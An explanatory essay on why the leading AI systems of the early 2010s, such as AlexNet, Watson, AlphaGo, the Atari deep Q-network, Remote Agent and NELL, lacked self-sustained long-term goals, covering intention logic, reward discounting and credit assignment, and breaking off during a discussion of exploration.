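# Why the strongest AI systems of the early 2010s could not pursue self-sustained long-term goals, and what would have to change

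## The 2016 claim and the systems it described

In September 2016, a panel of seventeen experts wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* that "no machines with self-sustaining long-term goals and intent have been developed", and that such machines were unlikely to appear in the near future. The report was the first from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford University project that convenes a new panel about every five years to assess artificial intelligence (AI) and its effects on society. The series now includes a 2026 report. Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, chaired the first panel, which began work in the autumn of 2015. Most members worked on AI in universities or companies, and a few came from law, political science and economics. They reviewed developments since 2000 and tried to foresee those up to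 2030 in eight areas of life in a typical North American city.

The sentence about goals was meant to reassure. It directly follows the panel's finding that AI was no imminent threat to humankind, and the executive summary does not define "self-sustaining", "long-term" or "intent". In support, the panel observed that each AI system was specialised for a particular task and took "years of focused research and a careful, unique construction", and that nobody had a "general purpose" AI.

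This is good evidence that no machine with long-term goals existed, because a program that took years to fit to one task is unlikely to acquire aims outside it. It is weaker evidence for the forecast, which also depends on how long programs would still need to be fitted by hand. The panel's general view of intelligence also set no fixed barrier to machines with long-term goals. It placed calculators, thermostats, Go programs and human brains on one spectrum, differing in "scale, speed, degree of autonomy, and generality", although elsewhere it doubted that a race of superhuman robots was even possible.

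The leading systems of about 2010 to 2015 support the observation. They were task-bounded, meaning that each system's objective, memory and activity began and ended with one task, such as labelling an image or playing one game. Some were also agents, systems that repeatedly observe their surroundings and act on them to achieve a goal, but only for the length of the task. Exactly where a task began and ended depends on how such systems learn.

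### How a neural network learns

Most of these systems contained a neural network, which is a large formula with many adjustable numbers called weights. The formula is calculated in layers. The first layer takes in numbers, such as the colour values of every pixel in a photograph. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by its own weights, adds up the products and passes the result to the next layer (in many networks, only if the sum is above zero). The last layer gives the output. The weights start out random, so the output is useless at first.

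Training improves the weights by small corrections. A computer runs an example through the network and works out the loss, a single number for how wrong the output was. It then goes backwards through the layers to find, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight moved a little. This step is backpropagation. Finally it shifts each weight in the direction that lowers the loss:

w ← w − ε · ∂L/∂w

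Here L is the loss, w is one weight, and ε is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. After many such corrections the engineers stop training, and in the systems of this period the weights normally stayed fixed after that.

The loss measures different things in different kinds of training. In supervised learning, each example comes with a correct answer, usually from a person, and the loss measures how far the network's answer is from it. The network's answer to one example does not affect which example comes next.

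Reinforcement learning has no answer key. An agent takes an action, its surroundings change, it takes another, and now and then a number comes back, the reward. The designers have arranged for this number to be high when things go well, for instance by using the points in a video game, or 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The rule by which the agent chooses its next action from what it observes is its policy, and training alters the policy so that actions that lead to high reward become more frequent. Practice comes in episodes. An episode is one bounded run of the task, such as a single game, after which the environment goes back to a starting state. In the simplest version, training looks for the policy π with the highest expected total reward,

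J(π) = E[ r(1) + r(2) + … + r(T) ]

where r(t) is the reward at step t and T is the last step of the episode.

The sum excludes anything that happens after step T. An agent can therefore learn to give something up early in an episode for a larger gain near the end, but training never favours an action for its effects after the episode ends. The theory does not require an end point, and textbooks also cover tasks that go on for ever, but the celebrated systems of those years were all trained on tasks that ended. Reinforcement learning was several decades old by then and had had few practical successes. The AI100 panel credited its revival to deep learning, the training of networks with many layers.

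### AlexNet

The best-known product of supervised learning in this period is the network now called AlexNet, which Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton presented in 2012 in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. They built it for the ImageNet contest, in which a program has to name the main object in a photograph from a list of 1,000 categories. The training set held 1.2 million photographs from the web, which people had labelled through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid jobs.

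Software first scales a photograph to 256 by 256 pixels and cuts out patches of 224 by 224, each of which enters the network as 150,528 numbers. Five convolutional layers then slide small filters across the patch. Filters in the first layer respond to edges and blobs of colour, and later layers respond to combinations of those features. Three more layers combine the results into 1,000 probabilities, one for each category. The network has 60 million weights. Training took five to six days on two graphics cards, in about ninety passes through the photographs. The objective was to raise the average logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label.

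The contest counted an answer as wrong if the correct label was not among a program's five best guesses. The Toronto team had an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. It achieved this by averaging seven networks. According to the fuller results in the 2017 reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, a single network had an error rate of 18.2%, still far below the runner-up's. In a prologue to the reprint, the authors explain that similar networks had disappointed in the 1980s because they needed far more labelled data and hugely more computation.

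AlexNet takes in a photograph, outputs a list of probabilities, and stops. The output has no effect on which photograph comes next, and the network keeps no record of earlier ones, so shuffling the contest's 150,000 test images would not change any of its answers. It has no reward, no episodes, and no actions for a policy to choose between. According to an epilogue to the AlexNet paper, better hardware and more layers had cut the error by a further factor of three by 2015, close to human performance on still images. This was a large gain, but on the same task. It mattered indirectly for agents, because a system that acts on its surroundings must first recognise what is in them.

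### Watson

IBM's Watson did act, with money at stake. It played *Jeopardy!*, an American television quiz in which three contestants hear a clue, race to press a buzzer, and gain the clue's dollar value for a right answer or lose it for a wrong one. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) explains how the system got from a clue to an answer, and one of its examples is the clue "In 1594 he took a job as a tax collector in Andalusia."

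Watson first used the clue's grammar to work out what kind of thing the answer had to be, in this case a man. It then searched stored encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles and literary works, with no access to the web during play, and found several hundred candidate answers. A quick filter reduced these to about a hundred. For each one, Watson retrieved more passages of text and ran more than fifty scoring programs, which checked, for example, how closely a passage matched the clue's wording or whether the dates fitted. The two strongest candidates for this clue were Cervantes and Thoreau, and the date check ruled out Thoreau, who was born in 1817. Watson then merged duplicates like "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe", ranked the remaining candidates, and gave the best one a confidence, an estimate of the probability that it was right. The ranking model had learned how to weight each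 score from old questions with known answers, which is supervised learning again. If the confidence was high enough for the state of the game, Watson buzzed. The process took two hours on a single processor, and three to five seconds once IBM had spread it over about 2,500 processor cores.

About twenty people had worked on Watson for three years when Ferrucci and colleagues wrote about it, so it fits the AI100 panel's description of a careful and unique construction. Adapting its underlying design to a second task did not take years, however. IBM also tried the design on questions from TREC, a standard evaluation for research systems. It answered about 35% correctly without modification, and more than 60% after a few weeks' work on new components and with a ranking model trained on TREC questions. People still had to identify what the new task required and supply it.

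The part of Watson that came closest to planning was its betting. Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues (2014), in *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!*, explain how it worked. Three hidden clues in each game, the Daily Doubles, allow the player who finds one to stake up to the whole of their score before answering. A sensible stake depends on how much a given score is worth at that point in the game, and the team used reinforcement learning to find out. Over millions of simulated games against models of human contestants, a neural network learned to turn a description of the game (the three scores, the clues and Daily Doubles still to come) into the probability that Watson would win. If V is that probability, S is Watson's score and p its confidence in the category, a bet of b dollars is worth

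E(b) = p · V(S + b) + (1 − p) · V(S − b)

and Watson could compute this for every bet open to it. In one practice game Watson had 11,000 dollars, its two opponents had 4,200 each, and its confidence stood at 75%. The formula favoured a stake of about 9,300. The team had added a penalty for risk, however, and Watson bet 6,700, at a cost of only 0.2 percentage points in its estimated chance of winning.

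The televised contest against the champions Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter ran over two games, and the highest combined score won. The team first trained a network for Game 2, used it to estimate the value of every combination of Game 1 scores, and then trained a Game 1 network with those values as targets. When Watson bet early in Game 1, it therefore took account of how Game 2 might end, dozens of clues later, but it looked no further ahead than the last clue of the match. Watson maximised the probability of finishing first plus half the probability of finishing second. The team chose the half after debating at length how much credit a second place deserved.

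Watson's betting calculation was designed only to win the current game, so people had to take a longer view when one was necessary. In certain positions in the final round, Watson calculated that the leader's best move was a small and rather tricky bet. Tesauro and colleagues overrode that advice in the first series of practice games, partly because a small bet followed by a wrong answer would look bad. It would also suggest that Watson was shaky in the final round, which opponents might exploit in later games.

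Ferrucci (2013), who led the project, dates the match to 14 January 2011, a month before its broadcast. Watson scored 77,147, Jennings 24,000 and Rutter 21,600.

### Siri, the Atari player and AlphaGo

Siri, the voice assistant Apple put on the iPhone in 2011, handled a spoken request by calling one of a fixed set of services, such as sending a message or looking up the weather. Even when a user asked for a reminder a month ahead, Siri was not pursuing a long-term goal, because the phone stored a date and an alert, and Siri did nothing about the matter in the meantime.

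DeepMind built a program that learned to play Atari video games by reinforcement learning, with the screen as its observation and changes in the score as its reward. Each episode lasted at most one playthrough, and each new game required training a new network.

DeepMind's AlphaGo played Go, a far harder game, at a far higher level. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, and there are too many possible positions for any computer to search them all. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes AlphaGo's two kinds of network. A policy network proposes moves, and a value network estimates from a position who will win. Both are convolutional, like AlexNet, but take the board as input instead of a photograph. AlphaGo learned first from a database of games by human experts and then, by reinforcement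 learning, from many games against itself. During a game it looked ahead along the more promising moves and used the value network, together with quick simulated games, to judge the resulting positions. Silver and colleagues report that it won 99.8% of its games against other Go programs and beat the European champion five games to none, a feat that people had thought was at least a decade away. In March 2016, six months before the AI100 report, it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, four games to one.

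AlphaGo is evidence that a lack of ability does not by itself explain the absence of long-term goals. It could prepare an advantage that took effect a hundred moves later, but its goal, like the Atari player's, ended with the game. Its reward came once, at the end of the game, for winning. The match score was not part of its input, so it would have evaluated moves the same way whether it was three games up or three games down. Even Watson took the Game 1 scores into account when betting in Game 2. Greater strength made AlphaGo more likely to win a game but gave it no goal to pursue afterwards.

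Google's self-driving cars, one of the AI100 panel's own examples, did not pursue self-sustained long-term goals, because a person chose the destination and the task ended on arrival. They can seem more like an exception because they drove on city streets, which nobody resets to a starting position. By 2016 they had covered more than 1.5 million miles, and the panel described them as completely autonomous.

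The goals that outlasted single tasks in these projects belonged to the researchers. When IBM's researchers first tried their existing question-answering system on *Jeopardy!* clues, it got 13% of them right. They then spent many months trying methods from the research literature, with little effect. Ferrucci and colleagues recall overhauling nearly everything, including how they worked as a team, before they settled on Watson's design in late 2007, more than three years before the match.

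Neither Watson nor the other systems had anything corresponding to that effort. A person set each system's objective: the probability of the correct label, the score, a win, or winning a match, with half credit for second place. No program could revise its objective or add another. After producing a label or finishing a game, each program stayed idle until somebody gave it the next task.

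## What a self-sustained long-term goal would require

A program that sits idle until somebody gives it a task clearly has no self-sustaining long-term goal, but it is less clear what engineers would have to add to give it one. In the AI100 panel's phrase, "long-term" refers to how far ahead the results lie, but "self-sustaining" could mean that the goal survives setbacks, that the machine set the goal for itself, or that the machine keeps itself running. A machine could have one of these three properties without the others, so the phrase is easier to test as four separate conditions, one for the long time horizon and one for each property.

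### Reach, persistence, self-direction and upkeep

A system has *reach* if it acts now for results far in the future. It has *persistence* if it keeps its goal through interruptions and setbacks and drops it only for a reason. *Self-direction* means the system forms and revises its own aims instead of receiving each one from a person. *Upkeep* means it secures what it needs to keep running, such as money, computing power and repairs.

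Software that plots a spacecraft's course may choose today's engine burn to suit an arrival six years away, and then shut down. It has reach, but no persistence, self-direction or upkeep. A fax machine that redials a busy number all night has persistence, but its reach ends at the next attempt, and somebody else chose the number. Two-year-old children have plenty of self-direction. They form new aims all day, but they drop most of them within minutes and depend on adults for food. A computer virus has a crude form of upkeep, because copying itself gives it more machines to run on, but it has no plan for using them.

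Any long-term goal requires reach and persistence. A self-sustained one also requires self-direction and upkeep. A biologist who spends ten years on a vaccine that an employer requested and funded is pursuing a long-term goal, but not a self-sustained one.

To be self-directed, a system must add specific aims that nobody gave it and change them as it learns more. It does not have to choose its aims from nothing, which humans don't do either. Human drives come from evolution, and upbringing supplies much of the rest. A machine could likewise be self-directed even if engineers had set its most general objective.

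### Agents and their agendas

Researchers were already debating some of these requirements in the 1990s, when "agent" became a fashionable word for software. Franklin and Graesser (1996) compared ten definitions in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* and then proposed their own. They defined an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it, and acts on it over time "in pursuit of its own agenda", so that its actions affect what it senses later.

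A payroll program fails this definition because the payments it issues do not normally change its later input, and because it runs once and then does nothing until somebody calls it again. AlexNet fails for the same reasons. A thermostat passes, because the heat it switches on changes its next temperature reading. Franklin and Graesser accept that result because they wanted the broadest class of agents and expected any sharp definition to give odd results in borderline cases.

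The word "own" in their definition covers both drives that evolved in animals and goals that somebody else designed into a program. An agent in this sense therefore doesn't need to direct itself. It doesn't need to look beyond the present either, since a thermostat qualifies and responds only to the current temperature. But the definition does include feedback, which every long-term goal depends on. A system that never observes the effects of its actions cannot tell whether a distant result is getting closer.

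### Commitment to a goal

Feedback does not explain why an agent should stick to a goal when circumstances change. The philosopher Michael Bratman took up that problem for human beings in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). Someone may want for months both to spend the summer in Rome and to earn money at home. Once they decide on Rome, they begin to plan around that decision by giving notice on a flat, turning down summer work and looking for a room. Bratman treated such intentions as partial plans that a person is committed to carrying out. Rao and Georgeff, in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (1991), credit him with showing that intentions have a role of their own and do not reduce to beliefs and desires.

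People have practical reasons not to keep reconsidering their intentions. They have little time to deliberate, and their later plans rest on earlier ones. Someone who reconsidered the move to Rome every morning could never safely give up the flat. A serious illness in the family would still be a good reason to think again. *Cohen and Levesque*, a short review from 1994, lists seven properties that a theory of intention should capture if it follows Bratman. Among these, the agent works out how to achieve what it intends, rules out conflicting intentions, tries again after a failure, and believes that success is possible.

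Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), turned these ideas into formal logic. They meant their principles to serve as specifications for artificial agents and as an approximate theory of human action. Their central notion is the persistent goal. For an agent x and a state of affairs p, the definition is

P-GOAL(x, p) ≡ GOAL(x, LATER p) ∧ BEL(x, ¬p) ∧ BEFORE( BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, □¬p), ¬GOAL(x, LATER p) )

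LATER p means that p is false now but will be true at some point. BEL means "believes", ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", and □¬p means that p will never be true. BEFORE(a, b) means that if b ever happens, a happens first. The agent therefore has p as a goal and believes that p is not yet true. Before it gives up the goal, it must come to believe either that p is true or that p never will be.

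A robot with the persistent goal of delivering a parcel to flat 12 should not give up when it finds the front door locked, since it can ring the bell or come back later. It may stop once it believes that the parcel has arrived or that the building has burned down. A belief here can be stored information that the robot uses to choose its actions, and it doesn't require consciousness.

The definition covers most of what persistence requires, but not the other conditions. A persistent goal can last a second or a decade, and anyone can have set it. The agent need not even act on it. *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (Creel, Menzel and Ioerger, 2007) examines this last problem, which the computer scientist Munindar Singh had raised in 1992. Suppose that someone has a persistent goal for a certain lottery ticket to win, that their beliefs about the ticket are always correct, and that they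 never come to believe a win impossible. Cohen and Levesque assume that nobody keeps such a goal for ever, so this person must eventually drop it. Under the definition, they may do so only after believing that the ticket has won or that it cannot win. They never believe the second, so they must believe the first, and since their beliefs are correct, the ticket has won. The assumptions therefore guarantee a win even if the owner does nothing. Creel and colleagues fix this by also assuming that a committed agent cannot put off acting for ever.

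Another of Singh's objections matters more for long-term goals. In the original theory, an agent could fulfil an intention only if it knew every step in advance, which is hardly ever true of a project lasting months. Creel and colleagues answer by separating commitment to an outcome, which needs no complete plan, from the stronger intention of an agent that is about to act and knows exactly how. Singh had also noticed that an agent could not intend the same action twice in a row under the original theory, because a persistent goal must concern something the agent believes it has not yet done. In the repaired version, the agent intends each action for its outcome, so a lumberjack can intend a second stroke of the axe because it should make a deeper cut.

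Cohen and Levesque also allowed for a looser commitment, in which the agent may drop a goal when the reason for it disappears. Rao and Georgeff call the stricter kind fanatical. A fanatically committed robot would keep trying to deliver the parcel after the customer had cancelled the order. Under the definition of persistence used here, the robot could stop, because a cancellation is a reason to do so.

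According to Creel and colleagues, this work helped to motivate STEAM, a system for coordinating teams of software agents that Milind Tambe published in 1997. The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence lists Tambe as a member of its 2015 panel, so at least one panelist had worked with a precise account of commitment. However, such a specification does not show how to build a system that satisfies it, let alone how a system could learn to.

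### Three ways of attributing a goal

The logic depends on being able to identify a system's beliefs and goals. No part of a neural network is labeled as a belief or a goal, so saying that a network "has a goal" can mean quite different things.

A system's "goal" may refer to the measure used to train it. Training adjusted AlexNet, for example, to reduce a loss based on the probability it gave to the correct label. Only the training procedure used this loss, so once AlexNet was trained, its engineers could have deleted the formula without changing any of its answers.

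The statement may instead mean that the running system represents an outcome and uses that representation to choose what to do. Watson did this when it compared possible bets by its chance of winning. A programmer can write a goal of this kind by hand, and training a system for an outcome does not guarantee that the system will represent it. Training adjusted AlphaGo's policy network to win more games, but the network turned a board position into a move in one pass, without comparing possible endings. Researchers would have to examine the network itself, not just its training record, to find out whether anything in its weights represented winning.

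People also attribute goals to a system because doing so helps them predict what it will do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance and set it out in a 1987 book of that name. Someone taking this stance treats the system as rational, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. In one of Dennett's examples, the designer of a chess program complained that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". This description was useful for predicting the rival's play, even though the habit arose from the interaction of other rules and no line of code contained it.

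Dennett held that if treating a system as a rational agent predicts its behaviour reliably and in rich detail, the system really has beliefs and desires, and there is no deeper fact about whether it has them. Critics have replied that internal organisation matters. Ned Block imagined a machine that held a sensible conversation by looking up each reply in an enormous table, and argued that it would have no intelligence.

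Researchers can test a claim about long-term goals without settling that dispute, because predictions made from the intentional stance can be wrong. The assumption that AlphaGo wants to win predicts its moves during a game very well. It also predicts that AlphaGo would study its opponent between games of a match, which it did not do. The four conditions concern what a system does over time, so an observer can apply them without finding a goal in its weights. Understanding the mechanism still helps to show whether the behaviour would continue in untested circumstances.

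### A thermostat and a chess program

A thermostat set to 20 degrees represents its goal minimally, as a setting that it compares with the room's temperature. It can hold that temperature for decades and resume after a power cut. This meets only half of the condition for persistence, because the thermostat cannot conclude that 20 degrees is unattainable. If someone leaves a window open in January, it will run the heating indefinitely. It also doesn't plan ahead, never changes its own setting, and depends on the household for power and repair.

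A chess program looks much further ahead. It may give up a pawn now for an attack fifteen moves later. Its final goal, checkmate, stays fixed whatever the opponent does because it is part of the code, but its intermediate aims can change. After each reply from the opponent, a typical program searches again from the new position, perhaps reusing some stored calculations, and may drop an attack it was preparing if another line now scores slightly better. A human player who has planned an attack usually sticks with it for a while, for the reasons Bratman gave. The program can do without such commitment because it can easily search again and no outside arrangements depend on the old plan. Both advantages shrink outside a board game, where a half-finished project may be worth nothing and other people may have acted on the plan.

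### Remote Agent

In May 1999, NASA gave a program called Remote Agent control of Deep Space 1, a working probe millions of miles from Earth. Operators normally steer a spacecraft with long, timed lists of commands. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues explain in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* that Remote Agent instead received goals to achieve within a certain period, such as photographing asteroids for navigation or running the ion engine, and worked out the details itself.

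One component, the mission manager, held a long-range list of goals and selected those for the next stretch of time. A planner then made a schedule that followed the engineers' rules about the spacecraft. An executive broke the schedule down into commands and checked their effects. A diagnosis program compared sensor readings with a model of the hardware, inferred what had gone wrong and recommended a repair. If a step failed, the executive could try another method. If it still could not carry out the plan, it put the spacecraft into a safe state and requested a new plan.

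The team tested this with simulated faults that looked real to the software. On 17 May, Remote Agent planned to switch off a camera, but the switch appeared to be stuck. The program dropped that step and made a new plan in which the camera stayed on. This is close to what Cohen and Levesque's definition requires, because the program gave up an aim it had found to be impossible but kept the larger goals that the aim had served. *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999), a release from JPL, the NASA laboratory that managed the mission, describes three later responses. The program restarted an electronics unit that had apparently failed, traced a faulty reading to the sensor rather than the device it monitored, and switched to other thrusters when one stuck shut.

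A real fault did more damage on the morning of 18 May, when Remote Agent failed to turn off the ion engine on schedule. Two parts of the executive were each waiting for a signal from the other, a deadlock that had not occurred in thousands of runs on the ground. The rest of the program was working, and the instruction to stop the engine was still in its plan. It had neither achieved the aim nor dropped it, and would have waited indefinitely. In their repair of the theory, Creel and colleagues simply assume that a committed agent will not put off acting for ever, but the deadlock shows that a real program can violate that assumption.

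People ended the deadlock, although JPL gives Remote Agent much of the credit in its release, saying that the program supplied the clues to the fault and then made the new plan that completed the tests. Nayak and colleagues describe more human work. The team queried the program, stopped the experiment, found the cause by late afternoon, and designed and tested a new six-hour scenario overnight. Remote Agent flew it on 21 May and met the remaining objectives. The two accounts are compatible, since Remote Agent planned the details on board, but the team decided to make a second attempt and set its goals.

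Remote Agent controlled the spacecraft for 29 hours in its first run and six in its second. The team had designed a six-day test but shortened it to two days, partly because the spacecraft was due to reach an asteroid in July. A single command could disable the program at any time, and Nayak and colleagues say this kind of control helped persuade the mission's managers to let it fly.

### NELL

The Never-Ending Language Learner (NELL) ran for far longer than Remote Agent but planned much less far ahead. Tom Mitchell's group at Carnegie Mellon University started it in January 2010. *Never-Ending Learning* (Mitchell, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) defines NELL's task as running 24 hours a day, forever, and each day extracting more beliefs from the web and learning to read better than the day before.

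The researchers gave NELL hundreds of categories, such as "sport" and "athlete", and relations between them, such as which athlete plays which sport. They also supplied about a dozen examples of each, and 500 million web pages. NELL then repeated a cycle in which several modules proposed new beliefs from different kinds of evidence. One module used the words around a phrase, since whatever follows "mayor of" is probably a city. Another used spelling, since an ending like "-burgh" also suggests a city. A further component compared the proposals and assigned a confidence level to each belief, and the modules then retrained on the updated collection of beliefs.

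By July 2017 NELL had completed 1,064 cycles and held about 117 million beliefs, 3.81 million of them with high confidence. To find out whether its reading had improved, the researchers rebuilt the program as it had been at twelve points in its history, checked about 11,000 of the resulting beliefs by hand, and found that accuracy had risen over the years. They could rebuild it because NELL's state at any time depended entirely on its stored beliefs, which also means that an interruption need not have erased any of its progress.

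NELL did this with human help. In its first 802 cycles, people sent it 85,088 corrections, each marking a belief as false. Most came from project members in the first two years, and from website visitors and Twitter followers after that. Because NELL learned from its own conclusions, an early mistake could spread. For instance, it inferred that phrases ending in "layer" were positions in a sports team, and classified "cloud layer" as one. Without the corrections, such errors would probably have built up faster, though Mitchell and colleagues did not run an uncorrected copy for comparison.

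NELL came closest to directing itself when it proposed new relations. It searched for sentences that mentioned members of two categories, such as a drug and a disease, and grouped similar ones. From these it might suggest the relation "drug has side effect". A trained classifier and then a person screened the suggestions, and 62 got through. Each new relation gave NELL more work, because it then had to find examples. A later tool proposed 86,000 groups of verbs as new relations, more than NELL's hardware and software could handle, and the team considered letting its Twitter followers choose among them. All these additions served the one task the researchers had set. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, from the early 1980s, had gone further in building new concepts out of ones it had invented, but Lenat never ran it for long because he thought it would soon stop improving.

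NELL also could not tell when it had finished a task. It found most of the world's countries within its first few hundred cycles but kept looking for more. Mitchell and colleagues note that it had learned no useful new country for a year and had not detected this. Once it had run out of real planets, it proposed "counter earth" as another. An agent with a persistent goal in Cohen and Levesque's sense can drop the goal once it believes it has achieved it, but NELL had no way to determine that a category was complete, so some of its apparent persistence was an inability to stop. It also did not try to direct its effort to where it would be most useful later, so running for years did little to extend what it could achieve. Its resources came from outside as well. Google allowed it 100,000 search queries a day, and American government agencies, Google and Yahoo helped to fund the research.

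### How the systems compare

The AI100 panel's claim is much easier to defend if "self-sustaining" includes choosing new aims or securing one's own resources, since neither Remote Agent nor NELL did much of either. If the panel had meant only that no machine had ever worked at one goal for years, NELL would be a counterexample. The panel is unlikely to have overlooked NELL, because Mitchell sat on the standing committee that set the panel's task.

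No system of the early 2010s had learned, across many kinds of task, to keep working towards a distant result. Remote Agent had worked for a day and NELL for years, but on goals that engineers had written in. Remote Agent's planner depended on hand-written rules about one spacecraft, and NELL's endless cycle was fixed code that ran components that learned. AlexNet and the program that learned to play Atari games owed far more of their behaviour to training, but they stopped when the task ended.

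| System | Reach | Persistence | Self-direction | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | None | None | None | None |
| Watson | To the last clue of a match | Until the match ended | None | None |
| Atari player | Within one game | Until the game ended | None | None |
| Remote Agent | Hours, up to a planned two days | Through simulated faults, until a deadlock | None; operators set the goals | Some; it worked around faults in the spacecraft |
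| NELL | Very little; it did not plan ahead | Years, but it could not tell when a task was finished | Slight; 62 new relations, which people screened | None |

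## Learning when the reward comes late

In principle, reinforcement learning could produce the long-term pursuit of goals that engineers had to program by hand into Remote Agent. DeepMind's Atari player, the most celebrated reinforcement learner before AlphaGo, could in theory have learned to prepare for the end of a game, but its training gave almost no weight to rewards a minute away. In one notorious game, it never found a reward at all.

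### The deep Q-network

The Atari player is the deep Q-network. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) first applied it to seven Atari 2600 games. The team's 2015 *Nature* paper, *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, extended the work to 49 games.

The console produces 60 frames a second. Software converts each frame to grey and shrinks it to 84 by 84 pixels. A convolutional network takes in the four most recent frames it has received, because a single frame doesn't show which way a ball is moving. It keeps nothing from earlier frames. The network outputs one number for each action the game allows. There are at most 18 actions, because the joystick has nine positions and the player may or may not press the button. The program picks an action every fourth frame, or 15 times a second.

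Each of these numbers, called a Q-value, estimates how much reward the program will collect if it takes that action now and plays as well as possible afterwards. To play, the program simply takes the action with the highest Q-value. The difficulty is in learning the values, since nobody can supply the correct ones as labels. Q-learning, a method from 1989, gets round this by comparing each estimate with a slightly later one. After every step it makes the correction

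Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + ε · [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s is the situation, a is the action taken and r is the reward that followed. s′ is the next situation, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest Q-value among the actions available there. As before, ε is the learning rate. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, and a reward's value is multiplied by it once for each step the reward lies in the future.

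Suppose the network's estimate of the value of moving left is 2.0. The move earns 1 point and leads to a position whose best action has an estimated value of 3.0. With a discount factor of 0.99, the later estimate is 1 + 0.99 × 3.0 = 3.97, which is 1.97 higher than the original. With a learning rate of 0.1, the update raises the original estimate to about 2.2.

A table of Q-values would need a row for every possible screen, far too many to fill in, so the deep Q-network calculates the values with its weights. Its loss is the square of the quantity in brackets, and backpropagation adjusts the weights to reduce it. Successive frames are nearly identical, and a program that keeps moving left trains mostly on steps from the left of the screen. Mnih and colleagues therefore stored past steps in a large memory and trained the network on random samples from it. The targets also shift as the network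 learns, because they come partly from its own estimates, whereas AlexNet's labels stayed the same. To make the targets steadier, the 2015 version calculated them with an older copy of the network that it updated only at intervals.

The first version of the deep Q-network beat all earlier learning methods on six of its seven Atari games and an expert human on three. In 2015 the network reached more than 75% of a professional tester's score on 29 of 49 games. Each game had its own network, which started from random weights and trained on about 38 days' worth of play. The design and settings were the same for every game.

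### Seven seconds of foresight

The 2015 network used a discount factor of 0.99. Training therefore aimed at a weighted total of future rewards,

R = r(1) + γ · r(2) + γ² · r(3) + …

in which a reward counts for 1% less with each further decision. A reward of 1 at every step for ever would add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 in this case. Researchers call this number the effective horizon. At 15 decisions a second, 100 decisions take just under seven seconds.

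The horizon is gradual, since a reward 100 decisions away keeps 37% of its value. But a reward one minute away is 900 decisions off and keeps only about 0.0001 of its value (0.99 to the power of 900). If the network's estimates were perfect, even that amount could decide between two otherwise equal actions. In practice, an error of one hundredth of a point in those estimates would hide it.

A system with short foresight can still play cleverly when rewards come close together. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, the network learned to dig a tunnel at one side and send the ball behind the wall, where it destroys many bricks in a row. Each brick on the way earned points, so training could lead the network towards the tunnel in small steps. The network would have found it much harder to learn to go without points for a minute to score more later, as pursuing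 long-term goals requires.

### Credit assignment

DeepMind could have extended the horizon to 10,000 decisions, about eleven minutes, by raising the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.9999. But a longer horizon makes it harder to work out which earlier actions caused a later success or failure, a problem called credit assignment.

*Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) gives the Atari game Skiing as the standard example of delayed reward. The player skis downhill through a series of gates, and each missed gate adds five seconds to the final time. The reward depends on that time and comes only at the bottom of the hill. A program that misses the third gate and then skis well receives a single low reward at the end, with nothing to link it to the third gate.

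Part of the difficulty is statistical. If chance adds independent noise of equal size to the reward at every step, the variance of the discounted total is proportional to 1/(1 − γ²), where γ is the discount factor. This is about 50 when γ is 0.99 and 5,000 when γ is 0.9999. The effect of one early action does not grow with the variance, so the program needs roughly a hundred times as many games to detect it.

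Q-learning has a further weakness because it learns from its own estimates. When a late reward first arrives, only the value of the last action rises. The action before it gains value when the program next trains on that step, so the reward's effect spreads back through the game one action at a time, and errors spread the same way. If every Q-value is too high by the same amount, the targets are too high by γ times that amount. A full round of updates then removes 1% of the error when γ is 0.99, but only 0.01% when γ is 0.9999. Halving the error takes 69 rounds in the first case and about 6,900 in the second. The "max" in the formula also adds new errors, because it tends to pick whichever action the network currently overrates.

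Badia and colleagues found this trade-off when they gave R2D2, an earlier DeepMind agent, a fixed discount factor of 0.9999. It averaged about −4,600 at Skiing, close to the human score of −4,337, while a version with a lower factor averaged about −10,800. Across all the games, however, the high factor made learning "very unstable" and lowered the final results.

### Montezuma's Revenge

Skiing at least gives a score at the end of every run, but in Montezuma's Revenge a program can play for days without receiving any reward. The player guides an explorer through an underground temple full of traps. To earn the first points, the explorer has to climb down a ladder, jump to a rope and across to a ledge, climb down again, get past a rolling skull and climb up to a key. The explorer loses a life by falling too far or touching the skull.

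The 2015 network averaged zero points, compared with a human average of 4,753 reported in *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020). The network failed before credit assignment could begin. Without any reward, every target in the formula is a discounted copy of another guess, so training gives the network no basis for choosing one action over another.

The problem of finding rewards in the first place is called exploration. The deep Q-network explored by acting at random, at first for every decision and later for a tenth of them. Thirty decisions take only two seconds of play, but a program that picks at random among 18 actions has a (1/18)³⁰ chance, or about 2 × 10⁻³⁸, of producing one particular sequence of that length.

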